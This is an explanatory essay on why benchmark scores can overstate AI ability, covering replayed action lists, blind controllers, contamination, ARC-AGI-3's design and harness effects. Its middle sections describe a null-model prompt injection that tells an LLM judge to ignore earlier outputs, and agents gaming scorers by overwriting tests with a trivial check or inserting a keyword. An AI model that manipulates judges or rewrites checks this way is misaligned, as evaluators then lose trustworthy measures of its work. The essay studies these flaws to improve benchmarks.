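A list of actions can also help produce an agent that does respond to its surroundings. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021) presents Go-Explore, a program that keeps an archive of the situations it has reached in a game. It treats similar-looking screens as the same situation, which keeps the archive manageable. To explore, it picks a situation from the archive, restores the simulator to that exact state and takes random actions from there. If this leads somewhere new, or to a familiar situation by a better route, Go-Explore stores the sequence of actions that got it there.

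Ecoffet and colleagues report that the stored sequences beat human scores in all 55 games they tried, and beat the best learning algorithms in 46. However, they list 60,529 for the stored sequences in *Private Eye* and 69,571 for the average person, which doesn't quite fit the claim about all 55 games. Apart from that discrepancy, the results are impressive for sequences found by random exploration.

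The lists alone would be fragile under sticky actions, so Go-Explore has a second stage that uses them as demonstrations to train a neural network. Ecoffet and colleagues did this for 11 difficult games, with sticky actions on, and the networks beat the average person in all of them. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where rewards are rare, the network scored 43,791, compared with 24,758 for the lists and 4,753 for the average person. The networks also outscored the lists in six other games, matched them in *Freeway*, and did worse in three. In *Gravitar*, for example, the score fell from 13,385 to 7,588, still more than twice the human score.

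The second stage would have taken too much computation for the other 44 games, so Go-Explore's scores on them come from fixed lists of actions. These scores show that a search can find high-scoring play, but not that Go-Explore produced an agent that could play those games under slightly different conditions.

Ecoffet and colleagues also tried Go-Explore on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up an object and put it on a particular shelf, with a reward only for success. PPO, a standard learning algorithm, didn't earn any reward in a billion frames. After both stages of Go-Explore, the trained controllers succeeded in 99% of trials.

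Go-Explore depends on saving and restoring the simulator, which is impossible in most real situations. *Frog Soup* (Li, Hao and Fulop, 2025) describes a simpler search with the same requirement. It was tested on *Frogger*, in which a frog crosses a busy road and then a river by jumping between logs and turtles. The program copied the game at every frame and tried each of the five available actions. It reached a score of 8, which took the frog across the road and two rows into the river, after 35 simulated steps and 90 seconds on an ordinary computer. A ninth point took at least another 1,320 steps and 23 minutes, and the search for a tenth ran out of memory.

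Li and colleagues estimate that a list of moves could score between 32 and 36 over the frog's four lives. They also tested o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, giving it the positions of the objects as text. Its best score was 32 without access to its past rewards and 45 with access. The comparison is rough, because the list's score is an estimate and the model's results cover five lives instead of four. Still, in the deterministic game, a search that uses no information about frogs or cars may do about as well as a language model that reasons about each move.

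### Walking without looking

The lists in the Atari games work only as long as the game repeats itself exactly. Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, built blind controllers that are much less fragile. They made simulated robots walk, hop and swim by moving each joint in a regular wave. The target position of a joint at time t is

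q(t) = a · sin(θ(t) + φ) + b,

where a is the size of the movement, b is its midpoint, and φ sets its timing relative to the other joints. The angle θ(t) advances at one speed during half of the cycle and at another speed during the other half. Nothing in the formula depends on where the robot is or whether it has fallen over, so one can calculate every target position before the robot moves.

A search algorithm chose the numbers in the formula, about a dozen per robot, using only the total reward from each run. The table compares the blind controller with SAC, a deep-learning method that reads the robot's sensors. Both trained for a million steps, and the last column gives the blind controller's score after three million.

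| Task | SAC | Blind controller | Blind controller, triple training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4,514 | 1,235 | 2,130 |
| HalfCheetah | 10,538 | 2,400 | 4,003 |
| Hopper | 4,039 | 1,241 | 2,056 |
| Swimmer | 240 | 356 | 357 |
| Walker | 3,192 | 1,508 | 2,500 |

The blind controller won only the swimming task. In the other four, SAC scored 2 to 4.5 times as much with the same amount of training. The blind controller still beat PPO in three of the five tasks. Raffin and colleagues expected it to swim well, but were more surprised that it could make the two-legged walker and the one-legged hopper move without any sense of balance.

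Whether these controllers are blind depends on what counts as part of the agent. A separate component reads the angle and speed of each joint and calculates the force needed to move it to its target position. Raffin and colleagues count this component as part of the environment because real robots usually come with one. If it is counted as part of the agent, the agent responds to its joints but not to anything outside its body.

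They also trained both methods on a simulation of a cat-sized, four-legged robot, then tested the trained controllers on the real robot. SAC's speed fell from 0.81 metres per second in the simulation to 0.04 on the robot, because it had learned rapid, jerky movements. The blind controller's speed fell from 0.55 to 0.36. So a blind agent can sometimes cope with a change of environment better than one that uses sensors. Walking is repetitive, and a steady rhythm suits many similar bodies and floors. But the rhythm can't help a robot get up after a fall, and random pushes lowered the blind controller's score in the simulation.

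### Reciting answers to known questions

A language-model benchmark is usually a fixed set of questions or tasks. A program can score well without having the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. It can replay known solutions, exploit a scorer that accepts empty or irrelevant answers, or guess from part of the input. Alexander's lemma describes only programs that replay known solutions.

If the questions and their order never change, a program could replay a strong model's answers. In practice, the greater risk is that the answers end up in a model's training data. The model then has to recognise each question, so it isn't blind, but it may still repeat a solution it couldn't have worked out.

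SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether programs can fix problems in real software, seems to have been affected by this. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, a 2026 audit by OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. At least 59.4% of the 138 problems in the audit also had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a good measure of coding ability.

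### The same answer to every question

Some benchmarks use a language model as the judge because people are slow and expensive. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, tested three of them with "null models", programs that give the same answer to every question. The judge in all three was a version of GPT-4. AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 instructions, and the judge compares each answer with one from GPT-4. Arena-Hard-Auto works in a similar way with 500 instructions. MT-Bench has 80, and the judge scores each answer from 1 to 10.

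Zheng and colleagues first tried persuasive answers, such as "Pick me!" or a paragraph claiming to meet all the criteria. The judge chose these over GPT-4's answers less than 1% of the time.

Zheng and colleagues then wrote an answer that imitates the format of the judge's input. It contains an instruction to ignore the outputs above it, then a fake instruction, "Output nothing", followed by two empty outputs. If the judge treats this as the real comparison, it has two identical answers to choose between. The judge tends to choose the first when it can't tell two answers apart, so they labelled the empty outputs to make that choice count as a win for the null model. They designed the text to work whether the null model's answer comes first or second.

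This answer alone won 76.8% of the comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, after the benchmark's usual adjustment for length. Zheng and colleagues improved it by adding a string of apparent nonsense to the front. They made small random changes to the string and kept those that made the judge more likely to choose the null model. They tested these changes on a separate, public set of instructions, so the answer didn't depend on knowing the test questions.

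| Benchmark | Null model, imitation only | Null model with added string | Best verified model, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted win rate | 76.8% | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto, win rate | 67.2% | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench, mark out of 10 | 7.75 | 9.55 | 8.96 |

Anyone who read one of these answers would notice the trick. Zheng and colleagues present it as a proof of concept, not as something companies had done, but they warn that a cheater could use a language model to write less obvious versions.

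The null model is blind, but the lemma doesn't explain its score. The null model would probably score just as well on new questions, where a list of replayed answers would be useless. Its score comes from a flaw in the judge, which better questions wouldn't fix.

### Passing by doing nothing

Agentic benchmarks give a model a task to carry out with software tools, such as changing a flight booking, and then check the result. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that an agent could pass some of these tasks without doing anything.

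One clear example is τ-bench, which simulates customer service. Some of its requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-changeable ticket. A good agent looks up the rules and refuses, leaving the booking database unchanged. The scorer checks whether the database is unchanged, so an agent that returns empty responses also passes. Impossible requests make up 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent based on GPT-4o, a capable model at the time, passed 35% of the airline tasks, which is less than the empty-response agent passed.

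A benchmark can reasonably count impossible tasks, since refusing a request can take skill, but the final state of the database doesn't show whether the agent refused because of the rules or never read the request. In another 2% of airline tasks and 3.6% of retail tasks, the scorer only checks whether the agent's reply contains certain text from the database, so an agent could pass by copying out the entire database.

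Zhu and colleagues examined ten agentic benchmarks. In seven, an agent could pass tasks without the intended ability, or a capable agent could fail them for unrelated reasons. Seven had scorers that could misjudge the agent's success. Some of the faults were similar to those in τ-bench. WebArena, which tests agents on websites, has questions whose correct answer is "N/A", and its language-model judge accepted an empty reply to them. This and a text-matching fault raised scores by 1.4 to 5.2 percentage points.

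To exploit other faults, the agent had to act. SWE-Lancer, a set of programming jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected archive on a disk that the agent could write to. Even without the password, the agent could replace the tests with a check that 1 equals 1 and score 100% without completing a job. A blind agent could do this by running a fixed script of commands. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, varied the numbers in its test data but not the data's size or layout. Code that worked only for one layout could pass, which raised the measured rate of correct programs by about 31 percentage points.

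Flaws can also lower scores. OSWorld includes tasks on live websites, and 13 of the 46 tasks in its Chrome section stopped working when the websites changed. This cut one leading agent's measured success rate in that section by 28 percentage points. Changing the environment is a good way to catch an agent that replays old actions, but here the scorer also depended on the old web pages.

Zhu and colleagues repaired CVE-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether agents can break into websites. In one type of attack, the agent makes a database pause and learns something from the delay. The scorer only looked for the command SLEEP in the database's log, so an agent could pass by putting the word anywhere in a request, even if the database never paused. This flaw had raised scores by 32.5 percentage points. In another attack, the agent had to make a website contact a forbidden server, but it could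 pass by contacting the server directly. Closing this shortcut lowered success rates by 10 points.

### Guessing from part of the input

An agent can also sometimes guess the answer from only part of a question. If a benchmark asks what colour the banana in a picture is, a program that never sees the picture can say "yellow" and usually be right. Researchers can check for this fault with a partial-input baseline, a program that receives only part of each question. If it scores well above chance, the rest of the question is less necessary than it seems.

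An invented example shows how a small clue can raise a score. Each question in a test gives two sentences and asks whether the first, called the premise, implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The test has 100 questions of each type, so always giving the same answer scores 33%. Suppose the question writers often used the word "not" to create a contradiction, so that it appears in the second sentence of 40 contradictions but only 5 questions of each other type. A program that sees only the second sentence can answer "contradicts" whenever it finds "not", and "neither" otherwise. It gets 40 of the contradictions and 95 of the "neither" questions right, for a score of 45%.

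The lemma doesn't apply to this program. Its answer depends on the second sentence, so it isn't blind, and it would do equally well on new questions by the same writers, so it isn't replaying a solution either.

In one of the walking experiments, Raffin and colleagues added random noise to one of the robot's sensors. The score of an ordinary SAC agent fell quickly as the noise increased, but another SAC agent, trained with the noise, learned to ignore the sensor and still walk well. The task therefore doesn't require that sensor, and a high score isn't evidence that an agent uses it well. The first agent depended on it anyway, so although a partial-input baseline can show that an agent could succeed without some of the input, it can't show which parts a particular agent uses.

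## How should a benchmark be built in the light of these results?

An agent can earn a high score by replaying a solution, following a narrow rule, exploiting flaws in the scoring or using knowledge that its developer supplied. No single precaution prevents all of these, so a designer has to combine several and accept the drawbacks of each. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, is a useful case. Leading AI models scored below 1% on it at first, but by September one model had reached 99.9% under one set of testing conditions.

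### Random events and new levels

Adding chance to a run, as sticky actions do, stops an agent from relying on a fixed list of actions, but not from relying on a narrow rule, such as the two-line rule in the random maze. It also makes scores less precise, because they depend partly on luck, and halving the error takes four times as many runs. This is expensive with large models. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, testing GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3's main set of hidden games, which are deterministic, cost about $26,000 at one setting, so four such tests would cost over $100,000.

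A program could also generate new levels, as Karl Cobbe and colleagues proposed for reinforcement learning in 2020. This exposes memorising only if there are many more possible levels than an agent can practise on. In the maze with five lights, 1,000 random practice runs would almost certainly cover all 32 arrangements, so an agent that only memorises would still get a perfect score. With twenty lights there are over a million arrangements, and an agent that had memorised 1,000 would recognise a new maze about once in 1,000 tests. But a generator tests agents only on the features it varies, so the two-line rule would still get every maze right.

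Developers can also generate their own practice tasks. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the Foundation's paper on the benchmark, argues that this weakened its two predecessors, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. In both, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. A developer can ask a model to invent similar puzzles, solve them and check the answers, then train it on the reasoning that worked. After millions of puzzles, the model has seen something close to almost any puzzle the test could contain and hardly needs to adapt.

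The paper's evidence that this happened is indirect. These benchmarks represent colours as numbers, and Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think matched the numbers to the right colours in its reasoning, although its instructions neither mentioned ARC-AGI nor explained the numbering. The model had therefore probably seen a lot of ARC data, but the paper leaves open whether anyone targeted the benchmark deliberately.

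### Keeping whole games hidden

A hidden test set stops developers from training on the exact questions or copying their solutions. The official questions in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 were hidden, but they resembled the public ones closely enough that practising on the public ones helped. The Foundation therefore hides whole games in ARC-AGI-3. It published 25 of the 135 games, and the other 110 are harder and mostly work differently from the public ones.

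A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The games assume only basic knowledge, for example that objects persist and fall, and avoid letters, numbers and conventions like green for "go".

To check that two games differed, the Foundation tested whether one program could solve both in at most half the combined length of two separate solutions. If so, the games were probably too similar. This resembles Dowe and Hajek's use of compression, but the test is lenient. If each solution takes 100 lines, two games fail only if a single program can solve both in 100 lines or fewer. Two games whose solutions share 80 lines would need about 120 lines together, so they would pass.

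If the games are secret, outsiders can't check them for faults like those Zhu and colleagues found in other benchmarks. The games could also leak, because testing a company's model means sending them to the company's servers. The Foundation therefore uses 55 "semi-private" games for these tests and keeps another 55 for its own competition.

A benchmark can keep its games private and still reveal their format. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, almost four times the previous record of 7.8%. ARC Prize attributed the gain to better reasoning, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed the model after the format became public and could have trained it on similar puzzles.

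The article also reports results from Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, where Opus 5 improved much less on its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but it scored below Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on data from the genre, although his test can't show what data Anthropic used. A second hidden benchmark in a different format is a good check on the first, but someone has to build it and keep it private.

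### Random play, recordings and changed inputs

Publishing the scores of blind and trivial agents can reveal tasks that require no ability. The Foundation ran a similar check during production. It tested games with up to a million steps of random play, which was not allowed to complete any level after the introductory one. It also rejected levels that a random player would solve more than once in 10,000 attempts. Introductory levels could be easier, and in one public game a random player completes the first level once in 355 attempts.

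A fixed script can score well even where random play scores poorly. Suppose a level requires ten key presses in a set order, with five keys to choose from. A random player has about a 1 in 10 million chance of getting them right, but a script with those ten presses succeeds every time. A benchmark should therefore also publish the score from replaying the best recording available.

The Foundation has done this for its public games. It released a program that replays recordings of human players and scores 100% on all 25. This is an instance of Alexander's lemma. A recording of a hidden game would presumably work as well, so secrecy is what protects the hidden games from replay. The Foundation excludes scores on the public games from its official leaderboard because a program can solve them by replay.

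Changing the input can expose a recording even when the game is public. A tester could start the player in a different cell and see whether its moves adapt. A tester could also make changes that shouldn't affect the result. Renumbering the colours in an ARC puzzle leaves the rule the same, so a large drop in a model's score would suggest that it had relied on the familiar numbering. Unlike a partial-input baseline, this check shows which information a particular agent uses.

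The tester has to know the right response to each changed version, and every version adds another run. A developer who knows which changes to expect can also prepare a recording for each. Testing what an agent would have done after an invented history goes further, but the tester must be able to copy and restart the agent.

### Scoring how fast an agent learns

ARC-AGI-3 gives more credit to agents that need fewer actions. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the agent takes a actions, its score for the level is (h/a)², up to a maximum slightly above 1. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels have more weight, so in a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the score and the last for 5/15.

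Suppose the baseline is 10 actions on every level. An agent finishes the first four levels in 10, 10, 20 and 40 actions but never finishes the fifth. Its level scores are 1, 1, 0.25, 0.0625 and 0, so its score for the game is (1 + 2 + 0.75 + 0.25)/15, or about 27%. A simple count of completed levels would give it 80%.

This discourages agents from trying everything until something works. The best entry in a 2025 preview competition, which explored widely to find useful actions, scored 12.58%. To limit costs, official tests also stop an agent on any level once it uses more than five times as many actions as a human.

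The score counts actions but not computation, so an agent may think for as long as it likes between moves. It also favours recordings, because a new player has to use actions to find out how the game works, whereas a recording of an ideal solution uses none for this and can beat the human baseline. Scoring efficiency therefore measures learning only if the game is new to both the agent and its developer, which makes it more important to keep the games secret.

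A human baseline is also a lot of work. The Foundation recruited 486 people and recorded 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. It paid each person $115 to $140 per session plus $5 for each game they solved, which comes to at least $56,000 even if everyone came only once. Ten people tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two of them finished it. This is what the Foundation means when it says humans can solve 100% of the games. The average person does less well, and OpenAI estimates human testers averaged 48% on the public games.

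The choice of baseline is partly arbitrary. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the baseline at launch was the second-best of the ten players. A revision in April replaced this with roughly the median of those who completed the level. Opus 4.6 ranked third of four models in the launch scores, with 0.25%, and first in the revised paper, with 0.50%. Differences this small are weak evidence of which model was better.

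### One model with two scores

A language model needs software called a harness to play a game. The harness sends the model each new screen, controls how much of the past the model can see, and passes its chosen action to the game. In September 2026, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games with two harnesses. The Standard harness works the same way for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning from one turn to the next and condenses long histories, using features OpenAI designed.

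| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did much better with the Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort, as TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* emphasises. With the Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

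OpenAI had found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out the game again on each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

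A harness that deletes part of the history changes how the agent maps histories to actions, even though the model is the same. Astra with the Standard harness and Astra with the Adapter are therefore different agents, and each score is correct for its own agent. Neither score measures the model alone, because the model was tested only with a harness.

Astra seems to have been able to learn the games itself, but it needed the harness to remember what it had worked out. The Adapter's features manage memory in general ways and contain no instructions for playing. GPT-5.6 Sol had similar features when it scored 38.3% on the easier public games, so those features alone can't explain Astra's 99.9%.

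Other harnesses do contain help with the task. Researchers at Duke University built one while they had access to only three games. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one other game but left it at 0% on another. *ARC-AGI-3* treats this as clear evidence that success on familiar games doesn't carry over to unfamiliar ones, but neither game is among the three that the paper names as the harness's targets. The evidence is therefore weaker, because it shows only that the harness helped with one new game and not with another.

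*OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, from The Decoder, reports that Chollet rejects harnesses made for the benchmark but accepts general settings available to every customer. He acknowledges that using different settings for different companies may make comparisons unequal, but finds this acceptable if testers report the settings and costs clearly. ARC Prize now publishes results for both the Standard harness and the Adapter. This is sensible, provided that people compare scores from the same harness. TNW notes that news coverage, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9%, obtained with the Adapter, to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, obtained with the Standard harness.

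Newer models have reached similar scores. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100.00%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, all from November 2026. These are comparable with Astra's 62.7% only if they come from the Standard harness. The benchmark can no longer separate the leading models from one another, but it still separates them from other models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for instance, scored 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1 in October but 5.81% on ARC-AGI-3.

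ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence. It points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

### A collection that keeps growing

If any fixed set of games eventually becomes too easy or too familiar, a designer can keep adding new ones. In *AI GameStore*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) propose testing AI on the games that people design for each other, which they argue exercise most of the skills people need in life. Legg and Hutter's average, by contrast, gives most of its weight to environments that nobody would want to play. Choosing games made by people, like Hibbard's preference for ordinary programming languages, deliberately weights the test towards human concerns.

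Ying and colleagues selected 100 popular games with good reviews from Apple's App Store and Steam, an online shop for computer games. They chose games that a program could recreate and a person could play within minutes. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote a new version of each game from a description. Software tested the code, and one of the researchers played the game and asked the model for corrections. This took about 30 minutes per game. People can also ask for variants with new rules, which makes it easier to replace games that have become familiar. Ying and colleagues published 10% of the games and kept the rest private.

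Seven models were compared with 106 people, who each played ten games for two minutes per game. The best model reached 8.5% of the median human score, using an average that gives low scores a lot of influence. On 30–40% of the games, models scored less than 1% of the human median. They did worst on games that required memory, planning or working out how the game's world behaves.

The models couldn't react in real time, so the game paused every second while they chose their next actions. Slow reactions don't seem to explain the low scores, because the models did about as badly on puzzles and turn-based games. The models were from 2025, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose quickly in 2026, so 8.5% isn't a reliable estimate of how current models would score.

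The collection is also narrower than the idea behind it, since it consists mostly of casual games with keyboard controls. The same model wrote all of them, so they may have similar designs. Other researchers, including Verma and colleagues in 2025, have proposed generating games fully automatically. Ying and colleagues object that such games may lack meaningful structure or have little to do with what people do. Human involvement reduces this risk but limits how fast the collection can grow.

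### A high average or even competence

Adding more tasks to a benchmark doesn't necessarily make it measure generality. Suppose one agent scores 100, 100, 0 and 0 on four tasks, and another scores 50 on each. Both average 50, but only the second is equally competent at all four tasks. *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns* (Hernández-Orallo, 2019) defines a general agent as one with similar success across a wide range of tasks. By this definition, an agent that fails at everything is also perfectly general, so a tester needs to consider generality and ability together.

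Evenness is hard to measure from one agent's scores. In Hernández-Orallo's example, one agent scores 3, 3, 2 and 3, and another scores twice as much on each task. The second agent's scores have a higher variance, although its strengths are no more uneven. If each task is a win or a loss, the variance depends only on the average, so it adds no information.

Hernández-Orallo looks at whole groups of agents and asks whether those that do well on one task also do well on others. People who score well on one mental test usually score well on others, which is the main evidence for a general factor in human intelligence. He looked for the same pattern in a 2015 competition for programs that play video games they have never seen. The data covered 23 programs and 245 tasks (five levels from each of 49 games).

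The average correlation between two tasks was only 0.106. If every pair of tasks had this correlation, one common factor would account for about 11% of the variation in scores. In one of Charles Spearman's early studies of people, the average correlation was 0.47 in a group of normal ability and 0.78 in a group of low ability. Hernández-Orallo concludes that even the best programs were not really general-purpose players, although the competition used new games to discourage specialisation.

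The true correlation may have been somewhat higher. On some tasks every program failed, and Hernández-Orallo gave these tasks tiny random scores to calculate correlations. Random scores don't correlate with anything on average, so they pull the overall correlation towards 0. The sample was also small, and the programs are much older than today's language models.

A high correlation between task scores wouldn't prove generality either, because Zhang and Hardt's benchmark of 100 copies of one task would have perfect correlations. The tester needs to use tasks that differ in what they require, then check whether the same agents succeed at them.

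An average can sometimes show that a system performed evenly across games. ARC-AGI-3 limits each game's score to 100%, so an average of 99.9% over 55 games means that Astra scored above 90% on every one. An average of 62.7% could come from similar scores on every game, or from near-perfect scores on 34 games and almost nothing on 20 others. Publishing the score for each game takes little effort and shows how even the performance was.

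Ying and colleagues instead used a geometric mean, which for four tasks is the fourth root of the product of the scores, and they raised any score below 1 to 1. The agent with scores of 100, 100, 0 and 0 would then get 10, while the even agent would still get 50. This method rewards evenness, but the result depends on the minimum score. With a minimum of 0.1, the first agent would get about 3.

*Efficient Test of General Intelligence Requires Cognitive Proximity of Agents* (2025), a preprint, also treats generality as evenly spread success. It argues that a tester can't rank another intelligence both accurately and efficiently unless the two are similar enough in how they experience the world. If so, a collection of human games may be a reasonable test of humanlike generality but a poor one for very different kinds of mind.

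### When a narrow test is enough

Many people use benchmarks for purposes other than measuring general intelligence. A manufacturer that needs a robot to repeat one movement wants to know how well it makes that movement. If the conditions never change, a fixed deterministic test is the right one. A blind controller could match a clever one on this test, but that doesn't matter, because it would do the job just as well and probably cost less. Alexander's lemma is a problem only for someone who wants to infer a broader ability from the score.

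A narrow test still has to vary whatever varies in the job. If parts reach a factory robot at slightly different angles, the test should include different angles. Otherwise, a robot that replays one movement may pass the test and then fail in the factory. But the designer can find out what varies by studying the factory, which is much easier than deciding how to weight all computable environments.

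Narrow tests can also answer scientific questions. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that ARC-AGI-1 was the only benchmark of its time that showed exactly when AI models began to reason about unfamiliar problems. Language models had improved on other tests as companies trained them on more data, but they remained poor at its small puzzles, which each take a person about 30 seconds. Then OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before answering, began to succeed. This is the Foundation's account of its own benchmark, but a narrow test plausibly showed this change more clearly than a broad average would have.

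Failing a narrow test can be evidence against generality, because an agent that can't learn a simple new game lacks an ability that a general agent should have, however well it does elsewhere. Alexander's lemma doesn't weaken this inference, because the lemma concerns only undeserved high scores. But the tester has to make sure that the agent had a fair chance. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol scored low on ARC-AGI-3 partly because the harness kept deleting what the model had worked out, although the scores looked like a failure to learn.
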